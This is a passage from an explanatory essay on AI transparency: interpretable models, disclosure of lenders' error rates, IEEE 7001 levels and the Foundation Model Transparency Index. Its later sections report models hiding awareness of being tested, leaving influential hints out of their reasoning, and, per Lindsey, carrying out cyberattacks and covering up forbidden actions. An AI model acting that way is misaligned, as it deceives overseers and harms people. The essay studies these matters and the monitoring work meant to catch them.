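Her claim applies best to structured data with meaningful variables, such as age, income or missed payments. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models mattered more, because it exposed false assumptions and problems in the data. After the team corrected these, its most accurate models were simple ones.

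Complicated models can also introduce errors. If staff mistype 1% of the 130 or so entries that COMPAS needs for each defendant, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin reports that such mistakes have sometimes determined bail decisions.

Simple models can be difficult to build, however. One of Rudin's methods looks for the set of rules that minimises this sum:

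$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

Here λ is the penalty for complexity. If it is 0.01, the method adds a rule only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list of rules would take far too long, but her team's algorithm found the best list for a set of Florida criminal records in under a minute. A lender could run the same search with several values of λ to see how much accuracy each extra rule adds, rather than assume a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

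Later writers agree with her only in part. Cofone and Strandburg consider the trade-off well documented but say the loss is often small, citing Andrew Bell and colleagues' 2022 study of public-policy problems. In medicine, *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) says that deep neural networks often outperform simpler methods such as logistic regression, though it notes that other researchers see no necessary conflict. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) defends explanation but accepts that simpler models can perform worse, and recommends deciding case by case.

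Much of this disagreement depends on the type of data. A readable model may lose little or no accuracy on a table of facts about loan applicants. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains on images, although she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too. A short list of rules could not do what a general-purpose chatbot does. Her argument is therefore strong against an opaque loan model but much weaker as a rule for every important use of AI.

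*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that the explanations she distrusts, even when approximate, can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that the hospital needed an opaque model.

Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. The reporting rule would fit easily into a system of levels and would address much of her complaint, because a lender could no longer claim to need a black box without having tried an interpretable model.

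### When tested accuracy matters more than an explanation

Medicine offers the best case for tolerating opacity. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors already make many decisions they can't fully explain. They prescribe lithium, for example, because there is evidence that it works, although nobody can explain why. London wants people to judge medical AI by the same standard. If an opaque program missed 5 cancers in every 100 and a readable one missed 10, a hospital that insisted on the readable one would miss 5 more cancers in every 100.

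The argument depends on that difference in accuracy being real and holding in the hospital that uses the program. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Such a model can do well in tests and then become less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment. She thinks an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, would have revealed the problem. If so, explanations can help show whether the tested accuracy will last.

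Critics also question the comparison with drugs. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* points out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to control how they fail. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) argues that even a reliable black box would erode respectful care if doctors couldn't explain their decisions to patients. Chan would allow its use for patients in desperate situations, or when doctors can confirm its results independently.

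Accuracy matters less when the dispute isn't about a medical fact. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that hospitals need explainable systems to allocate scarce resources fairly. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), a key cause of disputes over stopping treatment is uncertainty about whether doctors are withdrawing it because it cannot help or because they are rationing it. A more accurate prediction of survival wouldn't make the reason clear to the family.

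Rudin and London disagree mainly about how often a readable model is worse than a black box. If the readable model is equally accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box, and if it is clearly worse, Rudin's proposed ban wouldn't apply. Rudin wrote that she had never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, while London holds that in many cases the most powerful techniques are more accurate but harder to explain. A regulator can't settle this in general, but it can require an organisation that wants to use a black box to compare it with a readable model.

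### Using error rates to set the level of disclosure

The organisation that runs a system usually knows best whether applicants could game it or competitors would copy it, but it may also have the most to gain from secrecy. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) that knows more and has its own interests. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal. Government agencies are its agents because they exercise power on its behalf. Private lenders and employers are its agents in a narrower sense, because laws such as bans on discrimination give them duties to the public.

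A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but when it wrongly refuses someone who would have repaid, much of the harm falls on the applicant. The lender may therefore tolerate too many wrongful refusals, then avoid scrutiny by claiming that disclosure would help applicants game the system or expose trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg don't want regulators to take such claims at face value. Their test starts with information that an organisation can safely publish: how often the system makes each kind of mistake in each group (its error profile) and how its decisions are distributed across groups.

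In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 800 applicants in each group are creditworthy.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants wrongly refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 320 of 1,600 (20%) |
| Uncreditworthy applicants wrongly approved | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| All errors | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 380 of 2,000 (19%) |
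| All approvals | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 1,340 of 2,000 (67%) |

(Cofone and Strandburg call a wrongful refusal a "false negative" and a wrongful approval a "false positive". Other writers often use the terms the other way round.)

If the lender published only the last column, it could say it gets 81% of decisions right and that its two error rates are fairly similar. But the columns for the separate groups show that it wrongly refuses creditworthy people in group B three times as often as in group A, and is less likely to make a mistake in group B's favour than in group A's.

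Under the proposal, this gap creates a presumption that the lender has designed its system badly or in its own interest, and the lender must rebut it. The lender may have few past records from group B, which would make its predictions for that group poor. The regulator can then ask how well the training data represent group B, what outcome the developers trained the model to predict and how they tested it. The answers tell applicants little that would help them manipulate the system, and they don't give competitors a formula to copy.

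If the answers are unsatisfactory, the regulator could inspect the formula itself or send in an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The public would see the error rates and perhaps the auditor's conclusions, but not the weights. Readers couldn't work out the weights from the table, because many different formulas could produce the same counts.

The error profile also helps a regulator judge the lender's excuses for secrecy. A system that makes few errors in any group is usually hard to game, and its developer has the best claim to a trade secret because it probably invested a lot in the system. A system that makes many errors in every group contains little worth protecting, so Cofone and Strandburg would normally require extensive disclosure. Systems in between are the hardest to judge. In the example, the lender wrongly refused 240 people in group B, so disclosure might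 help many creditworthy people correct a mistake, even if it also helped a few others cheat.

Breaking errors down this way has already exposed a problem in COMPAS. The system had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

A real lender would struggle to fill in the table, though. It can see whether the people it approved repay their loans, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid theirs, so it would lack the figures of 80 and 240. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating them from test data or from a closer review of a sample of cases, and publishing both the method and the result. They would treat a lender's failure to produce any estimate as a warning sign.

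Without an estimate, the regulator could use the approval rates of 76% and 58% instead. In the example, this difference comes entirely from errors, because the two groups are equally creditworthy. Real groups may differ in income or debt, so their approval rates could differ even if the lender made no mistakes. That is a good reason to let the lender rebut the presumption instead of treating the gap as proof of discrimination.

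Cofone and Strandburg also don't say how large a gap must be before it counts. They leave it to experts and politics to settle which error rates are acceptable. The auditors may have interests of their own, especially if the lender pays them. The test is easiest to apply to yes-or-no decisions. For a chatbot that advises people on whether to apply for a loan, someone would first have to decide what counts as an error.

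## How is a system's level of transparency measured?

Before a regulator can require a certain level of transparency, it needs a way to tell whether a system has reached it. No meter can read transparency off a system, so assessors mostly work through lists of questions. Karanxha and Ofem (2025), in *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed 28 studies that proposed or applied a way of evaluating AI transparency. Checklists were the most common method, with 9 of the 28. (The two researchers stopped a search after ten irrelevant results in a row, so they may have missed some methods.)

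Two instruments score transparency numerically. IEEE 7001-2021 grades one system separately for each of five audiences, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index grades the companies that build large general-purpose models.

### Five audiences, five scales

The IEEE standard took more than five years to produce, from project approval in December 2016 to publication in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). Working group members described the draft in *IEEE P7001* some months before IEEE approved the standard (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021).

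The standard defines transparency as a transfer of information from an autonomous system, or from its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and in a form "meaningful to the stakeholder". Because designers can supply the information, a printed manual counts, as does anything the machine displays. An autonomous system is any system that can make decisions itself in response to some input, so the standard covers loan software and chatbots as well as robots.

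The five audiences are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each has its own scale from 0 to 5. Every level above 0 is a requirement, and the assessor checks whether the system demonstrably meets it. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time already offered or could easily add. It made the higher levels harder, and some depended on techniques still being researched.

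The information required differs greatly between audiences. For the public, a level 1 system must identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects on bystanders. At the lowest level, certifiers get documents showing how the designer tested the system. At higher levels, they may need the source code and, for a system that learns, details of where its training data came from. The lawyers' scale is mostly about the company. It starts with a quality-management certificate and adds an ethical risk assessment, a process of ethical governance and complete audit trails of all of these.

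The scales for users and investigators look like this:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works in general, with example scenarios | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident and can play them back |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A log, with dates and times, of sensor readings, users' commands and the robot's movements |
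| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done | The log follows an open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation | The log also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | The designers also provide tools for visualising the log |

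The users' column follows the August 2021 draft as quoted in *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024). *Mind The Gap* found no significant changes to the parts it used when IEEE published the final text. The investigators' column follows a shortened version for robots by Winfield and colleagues (July 2021), so the published wording may differ.

At level 1, the loan applicant with a debt ratio of 40% and one missed payment gets a leaflet about how the lender judges applications. At level 2, she perhaps gets an online tutorial. At level 3, she can click a button to see why the software refused her. At level 4, she can ask whether the software would approve her if her debt ratio were 33%, and learn that it would.

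The users' scale doesn't require the lender to show her the formula, so a system could reach level 5 for users without being fully transparent to them. The levels above 2 measure the quality of a system's explanations, which are often more useful to an applicant than an equation but don't amount to full transparency.

The scale has a weakness when the explanations come from a large neural network. An assessor can easily confirm that a "why" button exists, but the definition also requires the answers to be honest. To check that, the assessor would have to compare them with how the network really reached its decision, which perhaps nobody can work out. The drafters knew about this difficulty, and *IEEE P7001* lists the problem of whether something is transparent if people can inspect all its parts and still not understand its behaviour.

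### Why the levels add up for investigators only

Each level for investigators includes all the levels below it, but the levels for users don't build on each other this way. A designer can therefore offer users the interactive material of level 2 without the written information of level 1.

The difference makes sense because investigators and users need the information for different purposes. An investigator is reconstructing a chain of events. If a log recorded that a care robot moved "because the path was clear", she would need the sensor readings to check whether it was, and the time stamps to match those readings to the accident. The reasons are of little use to her without the lower levels. A user can learn roughly the same thing from a manual or a simulator, and may never open the manual after trying the simulator.

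A single number is less informative about a system's transparency to users than about its transparency to investigators. A system rated 4 for investigators always has a standardised log of its decisions and the reasons for them, but one rated 4 for users can answer "what if" questions and still have no manual. The assessor therefore has to list every user level the system meets.

Level 3 for investigators also requires a logging standard, and in 2021 robots in general had none. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft of one. "Black box" usually means an opaque system, but here it means the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which makes a system more transparent. It receives data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it can't interfere with what the robot does.

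A recorder that follows the draft could still leave an investigator with little useful data. Each record of the robot's operation must include the time and a checksum, a number that helps detect damaged data, but the fields for sensors, movements, and decisions with their reasons are all optional. This is presumably why level 3 requires logged decisions as well as a standard format. The recorder also overwrites its oldest records once its memory is full. If it had room for 100,000 records and wrote one every second, it would hold about 28 hours of data. By the time an investigator arrived two days after an accident, it would have overwritten the records of the accident unless someone had switched the robot off.

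### Grading a robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the assessment on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that connects to the internet. It has cameras for eyes, chats with children through an online chatbot, and can shuffle and crawl.

| Audience | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that covers risks such as addiction and over-trust, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
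| Public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European standard for electric toys, with descriptions of the system and how its makers validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

The bear's original design had no data log. An earlier ethical risk assessment had pointed out that this would make accidents almost impossible to investigate, and the transparency assessment assumes that the designers then added one. Without the log, the bear would presumably have scored 0 for investigators.

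Suppose the bear crawls to the top of the stairs and a child trips over it. At level 2, an investigator could see what its sensors registered, what the child told it to do and how its legs moved. She would have no record of the bear's decision to crawl that way, which requires level 3, or of the reason, which requires level 4. Those records may be the important ones for a toy that runs on a chatbot.

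There may also be no investigator. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, point out that no agency is responsible for investigating accidents with robots in private homes. The bear's rating of 2 means that evidence is available, but nobody has a duty to examine it.

The grades also don't show whether level 2 is enough. Winfield and colleagues would use an ethical risk assessment to decide what level each audience needs. In their second example, a fictional company called nextVac writes a specification for a hospital cleaning robot before building it. The company requires level 3 for investigators and explains that a higher level is unnecessary because the robot has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. This may be the best use of the scale, because designers who have to write down why a robot won't log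 its reasons must think about that choice.

### Has anyone used it on a real system?

There seem to be few if any published assessments of real systems under IEEE 7001, although Winfield and colleagues named use on real systems as one sign of the standard's success. RoboTED and nextVac are both invented. By comparison, 23 of the 28 studies that Karanxha and Ofem reviewed applied their method to a real system, dataset or use case.

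One reason may be that nobody has to use it. Winfield and Studley stress that all standards are voluntary unless a regulation or contract requires them. The IEEE Standards Association also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, that covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, but a loan applicant couldn't tell just from a mark covering all four which user level a system had reached.

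Designers may not find the levels very helpful either. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who build such systems, mostly in Europe, and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee saw one scenario from the standard, about either content moderation or credit scoring, and one of the first three user levels, which the standard recommends for those scenarios. Only 4 interviewees found the level appropriate, another 11 found it appropriate under certain conditions, and 7 did not find it appropriate.

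The credit scenario did worse. Everyone who saw it thought the level of transparency was incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the situation. One product manager in finance said that applicants need to know what to do next to improve their scores, and that an explanation they can't act on is just the company justifying itself. That is a fair criticism of levels 1 to 3, though level 4 would let applicants try out changes.

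The interviews took place in late 2021, before IEEE published the standard, so it is unsurprising that no interviewee mentioned a transparency standard. The sample was also small, and the study can't be used to estimate how many designers use IEEE 7001 now. But it suggests that applying the "measurable" levels takes a lot of judgement. An engineer with 30 years' experience looked at level 1 and said he couldn't answer whether he had provided accessible information, because it depended on who the users were and what they needed to know.

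### Scoring companies instead of systems

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a far better record of use. "Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point.

Of these indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and who can access it. The remaining 36 concern what happens after release, including usage statistics and protection for whistleblowers.

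The team asks companies to submit a report on their own practices, scores it, and then discusses the result with them. In 2025 six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, did not submit one, so the researchers collected the information themselves. They used AI agents to help with the search and manually checked everything the agents found. One of the lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says that the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

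IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 36. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Such overlap can raise a model's score because the model has already seen the answers.

The index is good evidence of what a company has chosen to publish, but weaker evidence of anything else. Researchers can check that a company has stated how much energy it used in training, but outsiders can rarely check the figure itself. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the index team scored considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues take to mean that scores depend a lot on effort. A company might therefore raise its score by preparing its report more carefully.

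Equal scoring also gives very different disclosures the same credit. Publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone download and test it, earns one point, as does disclosing how the company organises its staff. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were all scored on open-weight models, yet they averaged 30, compared with an overall average of about 41. A researcher who wants to run experiments on a model may find any of the three more useful than a company that scored twice as high but kept its weights private.

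### Why did the average fall?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe the drop as a deterioration, but the method changed between editions, so part of the change in scores may come from the method rather than from companies becoming more or less open.

In 2023 the researchers used only information that was already public. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but let companies disclose new information in their reports, and the companies did so on 16.6 indicators on average. These disclosures accounted for much of that year's improvement. The gain was real because the information was new to the public, but it came partly from the researchers asking companies for it.

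The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made some of them more demanding. A company could previously earn points for describing several of its model's capabilities, but now it must disclose which capabilities it optimised the model for. The researchers also merged older indicators on risks, limitations and trustworthiness into a smaller set, which left fewer points for that kind of disclosure, and added new indicators, such as one on the overlap between training data and tests. The group of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI included for the first time.

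The newcomers can't be the whole explanation, because companies that were in both editions also fell:

| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

These six companies lost 15.5 points on average. All were scored on the new indicators, but Amazon's score hardly changed while Mistral's fell by more than two thirds, so the new indicators didn't lower every score by the same amount. Failing to submit a report doesn't explain the differences, since neither Anthropic nor Mistral submitted one.

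We still can't tell from this how much of the fall came from stricter questions. Amazon, for example, might have lost 15 points to the new indicators and regained 13 by publishing more. Separating the two effects would require scoring the same disclosures against both lists. The best evidence of a real decline comes from one company's disclosures. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions that went into training its model, but in 2025 it didn't, which is a loss of transparency under either list.

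Comparisons within one year are safer than comparisons between years because every company is scored on the same indicators. It is reasonable to conclude that IBM disclosed far more than xAI in 2025, but much less clear that the industry became 30% more secretive in a year.

### Grading openness, or grading trustworthiness

Other schemes use a few broad classes instead of points. The Model Openness Framework, which Matt White, Ibrahim Haddad and colleagues proposed in 2024, grades a model by which components its developer has released under open licences. The lowest of its three classes requires the weights, the architecture and basic documentation. The middle class adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the training data.

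This is easier to check than either of the other instruments, because a file can either be downloaded or it can't. It also measures only access, so a neural network could be in the highest class even if nobody could understand how it reaches an output.

The Trust Calibration Maturity Model, which Scott Steinmetz, Asmeret Naugle and colleagues proposed in 2025, treats transparency as one of five considerations in deciding how far to trust a system. The others are how well people have measured the system's performance, what they know about its bias and robustness, its safety and security, and its usability. The maturity model rates each of the five at one of four levels. A loan model with a published formula and no test results would rate well on transparency and badly on performance, and a lender deciding whether to use it needs to know both. Unlike the IEEE scales, though, the maturity model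 gives transparency a single grade, so it can't show that a system is more transparent to an auditor than to an applicant.

### Two systems that both score 5

It is tempting to add the levels up. Suppose two lenders have their software assessed under IEEE 7001, with these results:

| Audience | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4 | 1 |
| Public | 1 | 1 |
| Safety certifiers | 0 | 1 |
| Accident investigators | 0 | 1 |
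| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The same total score can describe a lender that explains itself well to customers and one that an investigator could at least begin to examine. A refused applicant would much rather deal with lender A, because she can use its software to find out what would change the decision, while lender B gives her only a leaflet. But if a lender's software starts refusing creditworthy people by mistake, lender A has no record of what happened and no evidence that anyone tested the system properly, while lender B has a little of both.

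Giving the audiences different weights doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the weights. A beats B by 9 to 6 if users count double, but B wins by 6 to 5 if investigators do. Someone has to decide transparency to which audience matters more, and the total score doesn't show that decision.

Adding up also assumes that each step on the scale is worth the same. When Schor and colleagues asked designers how hard the user levels would be to provide, 19% rated level 1 as difficult, 50% level 2, 35% level 3, 39% level 4 and 81% level 5. Fewer designers rated level 3 as difficult than level 2, and the largest increase was from level 4 to level 5. Difficulty isn't the same as value to the user, but there is no evidence that the steps are equal in value either.

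The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the same problem on a larger scale. Two companies could both score 40, one by meeting all 34 indicators on data, computing and other inputs plus six on the model, and the other by meeting all 36 on use after release plus four on the model. An author who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her books could learn a lot from the first company and almost nothing from the second.

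Winfield and colleagues want assessors to report a level for each audience instead of a total. Their minimum for compliance is very low, since a system needs only level 1 for a single audience. A lender that published an adequate leaflet and did nothing else would have a profile of 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and could truthfully say that its software complied with IEEE 7001. They warn that this statement would be misleading on its own, so anyone who hears it should ask for the other four numbers.

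## Where do today's large language models fall on the scale?

No large language model is fully transparent to anyone today, including the company that trained it. Large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, are neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Outsiders' access to these models ranges from only a chat window to nearly everything the developer has. Intelligibility varies much less, because even the models that anyone can download are too complex to follow from input to output.

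### From a chat window to the training data

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, sorts models by what their developers release. Closed models such as Claude and GPT are available only through an API, which sends a customer's text to the company's computers and returns a reply. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Lambert reserves "open source" for models such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers also release the training data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between open-weight and open-source because Nvidia releases much of the data but not all.

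Suppose a lender uses a language model to read the letters that applicants send with their forms and recommend whether to approve each loan. A researcher suspects that the model treats people with foreign-sounding names worse.

If the model is closed, she can send it the same letter under many different names and compare the recommendations. That may show that the name affects the recommendation. But she can't look inside the model to find out how, and if the company replaces the model, she can't repeat the test.

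If the model is open-weight, she can keep a copy that never changes and record its internal activity as it processes each name. She can also alter that activity, or train the model further, and see whether the recommendations change. The lender benefits too, because it can run the model on its own computers. Rystrøm and colleagues note that open weights can let public bodies process sensitive data that they could not process with a closed model.

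With the training data and code, she can look for the cause. She could search the data for texts that associate foreign names with debt, remove them and train a new model. If the new model treats all names alike, those texts were probably responsible. Few researchers could afford to retrain a large model, so she would probably have to try this on a small one. She could also check whether the data contained the questions later used to test the model.

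The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that it scored 337 on an index of capabilities, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had reached 337 93 days earlier. Researchers who need the weights can therefore study models about three months behind the best ones on sale, though companies may have stronger unreleased models.

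Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November. Lambert's lecture, given two weeks earlier, lists the company's Kimi models as open-weight, not open-source, so Moonshot's practice has been to publish the weights without the full training data and code. Such partial releases are normal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, requires. A public consortium in Switzerland did release the weights, data and training code of its model, but the most capable models don't get such a complete release.

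### Why doesn't full access make a model intelligible?

Reading through a trillion weights at one per second would take almost 32,000 years. Reading faster wouldn't help much, because a single weight means very little on its own. Unlike the loan formula, a language model has no single weight for missed payments. Its response to those words depends on a huge number of weights acting together, and on the rest of the letter.

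The companies that train closed models have every kind of access and still face this problem. On Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's interpretability team writes of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a topic or the user's occupation. Researchers at first found individual neurons, the units that make up the network, hard to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts when they don't have enough neurons to represent each concept separately, and they trained additional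 networks to separate the concepts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into sentences. It uses two copies of a model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation match the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. When they used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

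The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true or readable descriptions, so a description can sound convincing and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

Outsiders can use such tools only on models whose internal activity they can see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another tool, which identifies the concepts a model uses partway through its calculations. They offer a public demo on an open-weight Qwen model. The researcher studying the lender could try these tools on Kimi but not on Claude.

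### Anthropic's interpretability team changes its aim

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them down into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

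One reason to study models' internal activity is to find out why they acted as they did when they cause problems, which they have begun to do. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Another reason is that such behaviour may become harder to catch by reading what models write, because more of the work may happen internally. Translating internal activity into text has gone better than the search for a complete explanation, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

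On the three-level scale, the team has moved from seeking full transparency to seeking a useful kind of limited transparency. Researchers may be able to tell whether a model recognised a test without understanding how the whole model works. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

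Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about complete explanations, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons are now understandable, even in models with trillions of weights. In the last layer of one early image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Ordinary design improvements raised the share of easily interpreted neurons to between 99% and 100% without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata calls the wider claim a working hypothesis.

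Replying to Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the big companies can tell whether the methods work on models with secret designs. Even if Cammarata is right about the neurons, someone would still have to work out how they combine to produce a decision. The lender with 3,000 readable rules had the same problem on a far smaller scale.

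### Is a model's written reasoning a form of transparency?

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. The written reasoning can therefore affect the answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation, which is written afterward. But the model also does calculations that never appear in the text. If the lender's model writes "one missed payment, high debt, refuse", those facts may well have influenced the decision, but the applicant's name may also have influenced it without being mentioned.

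Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested how much such reasoning leaves out. In December 2025, Mehta gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from a standard test, each with an added hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints looked like computer tags marking that answer as verified, and others were statements that a user who was usually correct believed it.

With a basic prompt that included only an instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time. When the prompt also included a statement that someone was monitoring the reasoning, the figure was 21.8%, not a statistically significant difference. With instructions to look for hints and report them, it rose to 100%. Results with the basic prompt also varied widely by model, with GPT-5.2 mentioning 2% of the hints and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioning 48.5%.

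Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, and in 99.4% of the basic trials they answered yes. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and deliberately left them out. This goes too far, because the original question was still in the conversation and a model could have found the hint when Mehta asked about it.

Mehta's estimate that about 80% of influences go unreported is too high because it includes hints that the models ignored. In the study's trials without an instruction to report hints, the models left the hint unmentioned 3,008 times and chose the hinted answer in only 382 of those cases, or 13%. Some of the 382 may have been ordinary mistakes. Still, they make up 10% of all the trials without that instruction. At that rate, a lender with thousands of applicants would get many unexplained recommendations.

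### What did reporting the hints cost?

In a separate experiment of 660 trials, telling the models to look for hints and report them reduced their accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%. The share of trials in which they chose the hinted answer rose from 29.5% to 53.2%.

The fall in scores doesn't show that transparency generally lowers performance. All the hints were wrong, so anything that made the models pay more attention to them was likely to lower their scores. Correct hints might have raised the scores. Mehta also didn't match the questions across versions of the prompt, so part of the fall may come from harder questions. The result does suggest that a lender shouldn't add "report anything that might influence you" to its prompt without checking how the recommendations change.

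The instruction may also have produced false reports. In 220 trials with no hint, Mehta's software counted a reported hint in 68.2%. But the software searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so it might have counted a response like "I see no hints here" as a report. The 100% figure has the same weakness. Mehta acknowledges that nobody checked the software's classifications by hand.

These flaws make the exact percentages unreliable, but other research supports the broader finding that written reasoning can be incomplete. Mehta cites *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which documented models using hints and denying they had seen them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide stronger support, because they found Claude's unspoken awareness of tests in its internal activity and didn't rely on searching text for particular words.

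The problem may be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Written reasoning therefore counts as limited transparency, and what it includes is more useful than what it omits. If the model's reasoning mentions an applicant's nationality, the lender has a good reason to investigate, but the lender can't conclude that nationality played no part just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

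### When another company built the model

Most lenders would buy access to a language model instead of training one. Rystrøm and colleagues call this externalisation. The organisation that uses the model no longer controls its training. If the model needs specialised hardware, the organisation also depends on a cloud provider.

This makes the cause of a problem harder to find. Suppose the researcher shows that the lender's system does treat applicants with foreign-sounding names worse. The bias might come from the training data, which only the model's developer can examine. It might also come from the lender's prompt, which may include an instruction to be careful with applicants who have short credit histories, as recent immigrants often do. Only the lender knows about that instruction, so neither company can explain the bias on its own.

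The developer's published test results measure a model's general performance, so an organisation that relies on them won't know how the model does on its own material, such as this lender's letters. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which gave employers illegal advice about tips, without enough testing on the city's own rules. Testing a model on an organisation's own material doesn't require access to the weights, so using a closed model is no excuse for skipping it. The lender could run the model on old letters from applicants whose loans it had already decided, then change the names and see whether the output changes.

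With an open-weight model, the lender could at least keep one version fixed and hire someone to examine it, but the lender still wouldn't know what was in the training data.

### When the model acts over many steps

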